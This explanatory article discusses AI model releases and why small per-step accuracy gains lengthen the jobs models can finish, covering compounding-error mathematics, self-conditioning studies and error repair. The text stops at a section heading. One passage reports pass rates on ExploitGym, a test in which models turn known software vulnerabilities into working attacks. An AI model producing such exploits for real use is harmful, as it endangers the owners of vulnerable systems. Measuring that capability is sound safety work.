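# Incremental AI Model Releases and Capability Jumps: Why Gains Show on Long Jobs More Than on Quick Questions

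## Background: model releases, multi-step jobs and the words used for progress

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers requests by producing more text. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each release new versions every few weeks or months. The same version can seem like a minor update to one user and change another's work, largely because their tasks differ in length. Someone who asks short questions may get answers about as good as last month's, while someone who hands over a job of several hours may find that the new model completes work the old one failed at.

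A release is a model version that a developer makes available to users. The developer may have trained it from scratch, trained an older model further, or changed little beyond the packaging and the price.

### What can change in a release

The most fundamental change is a new base model, the network produced by the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers do not repeat this stage for every release. According to Jordamøn (2026), in *The AI Landscape*, an independent newsletter, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first base model built from scratch since GPT-4.5. If so, the improvements in every version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 came from something other than a new base model built from scratch.

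One such route is to train an existing base model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A review of 2025 on software developer Simon Willison's blog attributes most of that year's progress to this stage, with labs running reinforcement learning for much longer on models that stayed about the same size.

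A developer can also let a model think for longer at run time, which means writing out more intermediate reasoning before it answers. Many models now have a setting for this. News Anyway's *AI Lab Product Releases Accelerate* (2026) reports that OpenAI added two, "max" and "ultra", when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The article also gives OpenAI's own results on ExploitGym, a test in which models must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-5.5 had a peak pass rate of 15.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, reached 24.9% with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit. The four extra hours raised the pass rate by 8.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 9.8-point difference between GPT-5.5's peak and GPT-5.6 Sol's two-hour result.

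A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It can have a very large effect on how well the model performs. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments that they have to work out for themselves. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs each model in more than one harness. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, reproduces the results for two OpenAI models of November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in one adapted to the provider, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 54.9% and 98.2%. On this test, the weaker model in the adapted harness scored far higher than the stronger model in the standard one. Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, made a broader claim in February 2026. In IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI*,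 he called the latest models incrementally better and said that "the real progress has been on the tooling". IBM sells such tooling, which is a reason for some caution about his remark.

The price may fall as well. Developers bill by the token, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, 20% less than the $5 and $25 charged for Opus 5. Sullivan (2026), in an analysis for *Fast Company*, gives Anthropic's figure for the saving in running costs as about 40%. If both figures are right, the new model must also use fewer tokens on a typical job, or a larger share of its tokens must be text it has already processed, for which developers charge less. A lower price lets a user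 with a fixed budget buy more attempts, or longer ones, though it does not improve what a model can do in a single attempt.

Some releases differ in little except their terms of access. Parekh (2026) explains in *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154* that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released together in September 2026, are the same model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has full safeguards, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has looser ones.

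More often, a developer changes several things on the same day. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with control over how much reasoning it does and "compaction", which summarises earlier material when a long task is about to exceed the model's working memory. *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope* reports that the price stayed the same. A user whose long jobs began to succeed that week could not easily have known which change was responsible.

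### Why version numbers do not measure the change

Developers choose their own version numbers, and no common rule ties a number to an amount of improvement. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used as a rough check on how much a new version has improved. GPT-5 has a score of 150.

| Release | Date | Score | Uncertainty range | Change from previous row |
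|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 146.6–155.9 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 | +5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.3 | 153.5–163.9 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 158.3 | 154.6–165.9 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.8 | 147.2–156.2 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | 151.2–160.3 | +3.9 |
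| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–163.8 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 156.4–165.9 | +2.4 |

The version number rises by 0.1 at every step in the table, but the gains range from slightly below zero to almost six points. The kind of change the developer made does not predict the gain well either. GPT-5.5, with its reported new base model, gained less over its predecessor than GPT-5.2 did without one. The uncertainty ranges are nine to eleven points wide, so the smaller differences are unreliable. This kind of index also mixes short questions with longer tasks, so two models with the same score may differ considerably on either.

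### The pace of releases

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the jumps between leaders are now more frequent but smaller.

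The gaps between leading models can be very small. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Another edition of Epoch's table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0. A change of leader by so little is closer to a tie than to an advance.

Counts of releases vary with what counts as a new model. Sullivan counts eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January and 22 September 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), reports the same totals, which average one flagship every 19 days across the two companies. It also counts at least 28 from ten Chinese developers, which shortens the average interval to about six days. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, puts the interval at eight days for the major labs in 2026, down from 38 in 2023. Tunguz (2026), an investor who seems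 to use a much broader definition of a new model, says labs ship two every three days.

Sullivan's analysis is the most useful of these because it separates new flagships from repackaged ones. Anthropic's average interval between flagships fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second half up to late September, while OpenAI's rose slightly, from 46 to 51. But the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either company. Many of the additional releases apply an existing advance at a different price or for a different group of customers, so Sullivan considers the release pace a poor gauge of technical progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released on 22 September, are examples. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* describes them as cheaper and faster versions of GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier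 that month. "Repackaged" is a slightly loose word for them, though. Engadget reports that OpenAI trained them by methods similar to Astra's and that they improve on the GPT-5.6 models they replace, so customers who upgrade get a better model even if the frontier has not moved.

Commercial motives also affect when labs release models. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told *Fast Company* that labs time releases to hold market share, win corporate customers or shape what investors expect. Customers also switch models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports figures from Vercel, a company that routes its customers' requests to many different models. A model's use there has a half-life of about six weeks, and most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Six weeks is plenty of time to judge a model's short answers, but not much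 time to learn how often it completes a job that takes days.

### Three kinds of use

In a single query, a person makes one request and judges the one answer that comes back. Asking what a clause in a lease means is a single query. Most early chatbot use inside Anthropic also consisted of single queries. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff had chatbots generate short snippets of code and copied the output into a text editor. If an answer is poor, the person has a chance to notice and ask again before anything else depends on it.

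A multi-step job is different because its parts depend on each other. Suppose a company asks a model to repair a fault in its billing software. The model has to reproduce the fault, find the code responsible, decide on the cause, write a correction, run the tests and check that invoices now come out right. Each of these is a step, meaning one action or inference in a job that later ones depend on. If the model gets the cause wrong, even a well-written correction will not repair the fault. An extreme example is MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The model works alone for up to weeks and must rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. In July 2026 the best score was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

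Per-step accuracy is the probability that a model gets a single step of a job right. The success rate is the share of attempts at the whole job that end in an acceptable result. In the billing example, a model might choose the right next action 98 times in 100 and still deliver a working repair much less often.

Per-step accuracy depends on what counts as one step, which is partly a convention. "Run the tests" could be a single step or a dozen, so a figure for per-step accuracy means little until somebody has defined the unit. The success rate doesn't depend on how steps are counted, but it needs a standard for "acceptable", and a repair that passes automatic tests may still not satisfy the engineer who has to maintain it. It also depends on the model's scaffold and time limit, as the ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitGym results show.

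In high-volume use, a model does many separate jobs, none of which depends on the outcome of another. For example, a retailer might have a model sort 100,000 customer emails a month into complaints, returns and questions. A mistake on one email doesn't affect the others. The retailer cares about the total number of mistakes and the total bill, so the best available model may not be worth its price.

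Market figures are consistent with this, though they are indirect. Tunguz reports that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many models, go to models below the state of the art. The six most used of these deliver about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* reports that models with openly downloadable weights handled 56% of tokens on Vercel's service in September 2026 and received 14% of the spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost nearly eight times as much on average. However, the same token count could come from a million small jobs or a few enormous ones.

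The categories overlap in practice. A software company may run hundreds of multi-step repairs every night, so its work has both high volume and steps that depend on each other.

### Incremental gain, step change and inflection point

An incremental gain is about as large as the earlier trend would predict for the time that has passed, and a step change is clearly larger. Identifying either one requires comparison with a series of earlier measurements, so a single score or the developer's description is not enough. OpenAI billed GPT-5.5 as a "new class of intelligence". At the same launch, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model "one step" among many to come and said that releases would probably become hard to tell apart, as AFP's *OpenAI says new model adept at making AI better* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) took the launch as a sign that models increasingly evolve through "continuous,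 incremental updates". Deciding between these descriptions requires some idea of the measurement error and the earlier trend, which Epoch's index could provide.

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes from bending one way to bending the other. People who write about AI usually use the term for a change in their work, such as handing over tasks they used to do themselves or planning projects differently. A software developer in Bengaluru described such a change in Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* after the releases of early September 2026. He said he could once plan on five engineers for six months with reasonable confidence, but two model releases later, one or two people might do the same work. The evidence for an inflection point consists of reports like his and records of what people delegate and spend. Users sometimes describe this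 kind of change as a "step change" instead, as did an early tester quoted in Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*. She called GPT-5.6 "a serious step change" for everyday office work, describing her own work without reference to a trend line.

A report of an inflection point can be accurate even when the measured gain is ordinary. Willison (2026) tags posts about coding models "november-2025-inflection". Of that month's releases, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 both scored slightly below August's GPT-5 on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about three points above the previous best. One of the tagged posts, from September 2026, describes the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI, which stayed near zero through February 2026, then reached about $150 by June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last rise began when staff gained access to the model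 later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending is good evidence that the researchers' work changed, but much weaker evidence of how much the model improved, since people also spend more when a tool becomes just reliable enough to do a job unattended.

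## How small gains per step lengthen the jobs a model can finish

Suppose the billing repair described earlier takes six steps, and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. The repair works only if all six go right, so its chance of success is 0.98 to the sixth power, or about 89%. If the repair took 60 steps, the chance would be about 30%.

In general, a model with per-step accuracy p completes a job of n steps with probability

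p^n

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that the model never repairs an error, so one mistake ruins the job. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real models, but the formula still explains much of why two models that seem similar on short questions can differ on long jobs.

If one model gets 99% of steps right and a newer one gets 99.5%, the older model makes an average of one error in 100 steps and the newer one makes one in 200. Few people who ask one question at a time would notice the difference. But on a job of 100 steps, the older model succeeds 36.6% of the time and the newer one 60.6%.

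### From success rate to horizon length

The same formula can give the length of job that a model completes at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Proposition 1 in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) relates a model's accuracy per step to its horizon, the number of steps it can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of about 69 steps, and a newer model with 99.5% accuracy has one of about 138. At an 80% success rate, the horizons fall to about 22 and 45 steps, but the newer model's is still twice as long.

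Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% horizon because it halves the error rate. When the error rate e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so the horizon is roughly 0.693/e. Going from 90% to 90.5% is also a gain of half a point, but it removes only one error in twenty, so the horizon grows only from 6.6 steps to 6.9.

This comparison doesn't depend on what counts as a step. If an evaluator counts every ten actions as one step, both models' horizons become ten times shorter when measured in steps, and the newer model's is still twice as long as the older one's.

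### The length at which two models differ most

The gap between the two models is small on short jobs, grows, and then shrinks again:

| Steps in the job | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.5% per step | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 17.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 24.0 | 1.7 |
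| 138 | 25.0% | 50.1% | 25.1 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 36.7% | 23.3 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 7.5 | 12 |

Two steps at 99.5% reliability are almost exactly as risky as one step at 99%, since 0.995 squared is about 0.990. So if the newer model completes a job with probability x, the older one completes it with probability of about x². The gap, x − x², peaks at 25 percentage points when x is one half. When a release halves the error rate per step, the gap is therefore largest on jobs that the new model completes half the time, which here are about 138 steps long.

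The peak is fairly broad, with a gap of more than 20 points for any job between about 65 and 256 steps. On much shorter jobs both models nearly always succeed, so a test made of such jobs has a ceiling effect and can't separate them. On much longer jobs both nearly always fail.

The ratio of the success rates keeps growing as jobs get longer, though. At 500 steps the older model succeeds about once in 150 attempts and the newer one about once in 12. That difference would be very useful to someone who can make dozens of attempts and easily recognise a good result, but both models are close to useless at that length for someone with only one attempt.

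A smaller improvement produces a smaller maximum gap between the old and new models' success rates. If a release cuts the error rate by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 86, but the success rates never differ by more than about 8 points. If it cuts the error rate to a tenth of its old level, the gap reaches about 70 points. So compounding can't turn every modest release into a large one on long jobs. The half-point gain in the worked example matters a great deal because the older model's error rate was only 1%, so the gain cut it in half.

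### Growth with accuracy and growth over time

People often merge the claim that the horizon grows ever faster as per-step accuracy approaches 100% with the claim that it grows exponentially over time.

The 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, so it rises without limit as accuracy nears 100%. It is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,900 at 99.99%. An extra tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step at 90%, but nearly eight steps at 99%. Sinha and colleagues differentiate the formula to show that, close to perfect accuracy, the steps gained from a fixed improvement are proportional to 1/(1 − p)², where p is the accuracy per step.

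The second claim also depends on how fast the error rate falls, because the formula doesn't include time. The horizon grows exponentially over time only if the error rate keeps falling by a constant fraction in each period. For the horizon to double every four months, the error rate has to halve in the same time. Starting from 1%, it would have to fall to 0.5%, 0.25% and then 0.125% within a year. Accuracy would rise by 0.5 percentage points, then 0.25, then 0.125, which looks as if the model is running out of room to improve, but the horizon would grow from 69 steps to 138, 277 and then 554.

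This is the illusion in the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues. METR's measurements at the time showed that the length of software tasks leading models could complete was doubling every seven months, and Sinha and colleagues calculated that such steady doubling is compatible with ever smaller gains in per-step accuracy. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so the comparison assumes that a task that takes twice as long has about twice as many steps.

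The paper's abstract describes small accuracy gains as compounding into "exponential improvements" in task length, but the text around Proposition 1 correctly describes the growth as hyperbolic. The difference affects what to expect next. If developers remove a shrinking share of the remaining errors each year, the horizon still lengthens, but more slowly than an exponential. If they instead raise accuracy by a fixed number of percentage points each year, the horizon eventually grows faster than an exponential, though this can't last, since accuracy can't pass 100%.

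How hard it is to remove errors is therefore a separate question. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, has described reliability as a "march of nines", from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. Superagent (2025), a company blog, quotes him as saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work". If this holds for per-step accuracy, a constant amount of work each year would make the horizon ten times longer at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. But the same blog interprets his remark to mean that each nine takes as much work as all the earlier ones combined. In that case, the total work would double with every nine, and each tenfold gain would take longer and longer to reach. The quotation supports the first reading, but his experience with cars is only suggestive about language models either way.

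### One formula, two opposite conclusions

The formula first became well known in AI as an argument against language models. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who then also worked at Meta, made the argument in his opening statement at a debate on 24 March 2023, announced in New York University's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). These models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time and choose each based on those before it. In posts reproduced in a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^n with each token counted as a step. This probability shrinks towards zero as answers get longer.

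LeCun accepted that training could make e smaller but thought it could not eliminate the problem. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), his slides for a lecture at Harvard, he called autoregressive language models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He wanted models that don't write one token after another.

The formula gives very short horizons when applied to tokens. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that a model with a 1% error rate per token has even odds of a correct answer at only about 70 tokens. With a 0.1% error rate, it reaches even odds at about 700. To write a correct program of 10,000 tokens half the time, a model would need an error rate of about 0.007% per token. A model that manages this must either make errors that rarely or make many errors that don't ruin the program.

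Early critics argued for the latter. One commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The chance of a correct result then falls and rises again, which the formula doesn't allow. LeCun has since stated the condition more openly. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), he conceded in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows the words "assuming independence of errors" beside the formula in a later set of slides.

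The forum post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* used the same mathematics to reach the opposite conclusion. It replied to the argument that further spending looks wasteful beyond some level, because each additional point of benchmark accuracy tends to require a multiple of the data and computing power that the last one did. The post objected that most of those benchmarks test one or a few steps, while most of the economic value lies in long tasks. If all k steps of a task must succeed, a small relative gain in per-step accuracy produces a relative gain in the chance of success about k times as large.

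The post initially made the mistake of saying that success on the whole task improves exponentially with accuracy. A commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that success on a task of fixed length k is accuracy raised to the power k, which is a polynomial in accuracy. The longest task that a model can complete at a fixed success rate, however, grows without limit as accuracy approaches 1. The formula for H is the same as the commenter's expression for this length, log(c)/log(x), where c is the success rate and x is the accuracy. Sinha and colleagues later made this formula the starting point of their paper, and they credit LeCun with the assumptions.

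Both arguments are mathematically sound, but they start from different assumptions. LeCun held the error rate fixed, so success must eventually approach zero as the output gets longer. Sinha and colleagues instead fixed the success rate and let the error rate fall, which allows the horizon to grow without limit. To succeed half the time on a 200-step job, a model needs an error rate below about 0.35%. How low developers can push the error rate is still in dispute, and the formula can't be used to settle it. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun still considers the models essentially a dead end and favours "world models" that also learn from images, video and other noisy data.

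### What happens when the assumptions fail

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Each of the three assumptions can fail. Some failures make a long job more likely to be finished than independent compounding predicts, and others make it less likely.

Most jobs have some steps that are much harder than others, whereas the formula assumes constant accuracy. Suppose a model gets 99 steps of a job right 99.5% of the time and one step right only half the time. Its average accuracy is 99%, for which the formula predicts 37% success, but the true figure is 30%. If a new release raises accuracy on the hard step to 90% and changes nothing else, success rises to 55%, although average accuracy rises by only 0.4 percentage points. A user would see a sudden improvement on this kind of job and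 perhaps none on others of the same length.

Accuracy may also fall as a job goes on. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate as a starting value plus an amount proportional to the number of steps already taken. Under this model, a release that lowers only the starting value extends the horizon less than the simple formula predicts. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step, the 50% horizon is about 54 steps. Halving the starting value extends it to about 78 steps rather than doubling it.

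A mistake can make the next one more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found in some models. But if the model can't repair mistakes, the first one ruins the job and later ones make no difference. The success rate then depends only on the hazard rate at each step, which is the chance of failing at that step given no failure so far. Multiplying together the chances of avoiding failure at each step gives the exact success rate, even if errors aren't independent. For models whose mistakes make later ones more likely, an evaluator who includes the steps after a mistake in the average will get a per-step accuracy that is too low for this calculation, and will underestimate how often the model succeeds.

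A different kind of dependence arises when a model is better at some jobs than others. A model that makes no errors on half of its jobs and gets 98% of steps right on the other half has an average accuracy of 99%. It completes 57% of 100-step jobs, more than the 37% the formula gives, because its errors are concentrated in the jobs it is bad at. Dependence can also lower the success rate. A model that made exactly one error in every 100-step job would have the same 99% accuracy but would never succeed.

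*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on 19 models, using chains of up to 20 subtasks that each involved requests to a simulated web service. The researchers multiplied together each model's success rates on the separate subtasks and compared the result with its success rate on whole chains. For two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were almost identical, at about 84%. For 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

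A false assumption of independence isn't the only possible explanation for this large discrepancy. The grader checked only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, so a model could skip or fail some of the others and still pass. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains typically used only 14 requests. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the gap, and suggest that the rest arises because a model that does well early in a chain tends to do well later too. They don't estimate how much each contributes. The result is good evidence against multiplying subtask scores on this test, but weaker evidence about how errors depend on each other in general.

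A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can finish jobs much longer than its per-step accuracy would suggest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a calculation in which a job is always either clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step, a clean job has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated job has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, the job has about a 5% chance of being clean after 100 steps. If the model has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated job at each step, the chance is about 60%.

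The numbers are invented, but the reason for the improvement is general. A contaminated job is five times as likely to recover at any step as to fail, so only about one error in six causes the job to fail. The model therefore finishes 100-step jobs about as often as the 99.5% model in the worked example, which has no repair, even though its error rate is six times as high (3% compared with 0.5%). A release that improved only error repair could lengthen the horizon considerably without any gain in per-step accuracy, provided that the model notices its errors before they do permanent damage.

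## How errors spread or get repaired within a long job

Independent compounding assumes that a model is as accurate on its hundredth step as on its first. To test this, Sinha and colleagues needed a job whose steps were all equally easy, so that any decline in accuracy could only come from the job's length.

The task is to keep a running total. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the value, adds it to the total and reports the result. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the job requires and the sequence of words is the plan, so the model only has to carry the plan out.

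One study tested seven models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, without letting them write out any reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% per turn or lower to produce that result, which doesn't fit a near-perfect start. Accuracy on individual turns did fall as the job went on.

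Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones. This is a little surprising, because a larger model's main advantage is usually that it knows more, and this task requires no outside knowledge. A quick question would have shown almost none of the difference, since most of the models were nearly perfect on a single turn.

The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. They seem to have trouble keeping track of a changing total while doing something else.

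In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness by chaining school mathematics problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next. Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Further training on single problems raised the two-problem figure to just 39.4%, while training on single problems and then on two-problem chains raised it to 56.2%. Developers can therefore improve performance on longer jobs by training models on longer problems.

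This is the opposite of the APIFlow-Bench result, perhaps partly because every answer in the mathematics chains affects the final answer, which was not true of the subtasks in APIFlow-Bench.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The decline in the running-sum task could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted that turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

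Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone does some harm. Larger models were less affected, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) were nearly perfect. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the researchers planted more errors, even for those three models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of the text before it, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

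Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to pursue a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the chat history omits their earlier reasoning, so they work out each turn afresh. The reasoning they wrote did not refer to their previous answers.

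Other remedies worked less well. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step, without the training that thinking models receive, still made more errors after seeing errors. Asking models to recheck the total on every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only because the task never requires older information.

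The running sum is an artificial task, so the researchers also read annotated failures from more realistic tests. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household tasks). These figures are rough because an agent may instead repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try.

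Later work also casts doubt on the idea that thinking solves the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two incorrect solutions attached, and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | No earlier attempt shown | One wrong attempt shown | Change in points |
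|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | −3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | −5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | −11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | −23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | −33.2 |

The two strongest models lost the least. On three other sets of competition problems, GPT-5's change ranged from a loss of 6.3 points to a gain of 1.2, but the sets are so small that its losses are hard to tell from noise. The open models' large drops are much clearer, and they include a drop for a model from the Qwen3 family, which had seemed immune in the running-sum task. The results probably differ because a model in the running-sum task can ignore old totals and add up the words again, whereas here it had to read a plausible wrong argument about the problem it was solving.

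Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, Cheng and colleagues found that the new solutions still resembled the wrong one in structure. When they had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answer repeatedly, its accuracy gradually fell, while the accuracy of a majority vote among fresh answers rose steadily.

Starting again may therefore be better than revising, at least for weaker models. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared the two approaches on short programming problems. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored 6.1 percentage points lower when they could see their own failed program than when they started fresh. Adding solved examples from other problems did not lower scores, so the extra text was not the cause. The difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

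A model's accuracy in a fresh conversation does not always predict its accuracy when the conversation already contains wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on the same problems with and without two earlier wrong answers in the conversation. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

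### How many steps models managed in one reply in 2025

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a whole list of words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. Thinking models did far better:

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Accuracy per step if constant |
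|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

The last column applies the compounding formula to the published step counts. If the formula holds, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet differed by only about 0.04 percentage points in per-step accuracy, although GPT-5 could add up a list five times as long. Newer releases have replaced all four models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

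The researchers consider success on this task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs, which offer many possible actions and often more than one good plan. Because a sum can be worked out in any order, they repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, where order matters, and found a similar pattern. Their measure of success also gives no credit for self-correction. In the version with many turns, a single wrong total ends the run, even if the model corrects it on the next turn.

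### Adding repair to the arithmetic

Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong on the first attempt but catches and fixes half of these errors before anything else depends on them. Then 0.5% of steps contain a lasting error, and the 50% horizon is 138 steps. If a new release still gets 1% of steps wrong on the first attempt but fixes 90% of those errors, the share of steps with a lasting error falls to 0.1% and the horizon grows to 693 steps, five times as long.

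If e is the first-attempt error rate and r is the share of errors repaired, the 50% horizon is approximately

H = 0.693 / (e × (1 − r))

| Errors repaired | Steps with a lasting error | 50% horizon | Success on a 200-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 steps | 13% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 steps | 37% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 steps | 82% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 1,386 steps | 90% |

A model that repairs half of its errors would need to cut its first-attempt error rate from 1% to 0.2% to reach the same 693 steps. Better repair and better first attempts have the same effect in the formula, but only better first attempts would show in answers to quick questions.

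A one-step question barely shows the gain from better repair. Both releases get the first attempt right 99% of the time, and even when they can check it, their accuracy differs by only 0.4 points. Often, a one-step question also gives the model nothing to check its answer against. In the billing job described earlier, the model might not learn that it has misdiagnosed the fault until several steps later, when a test fails or an invoice comes out wrong.

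The calculation assumes that repairs never do any damage. If the model also ruins one good step in a thousand by "correcting" it, raising the repair rate from 50% to 90% increases the horizon from about 115 steps to 348, so it triples instead of growing fivefold. As errors become rarer, unnecessary corrections make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

### How often agents repair their mistakes

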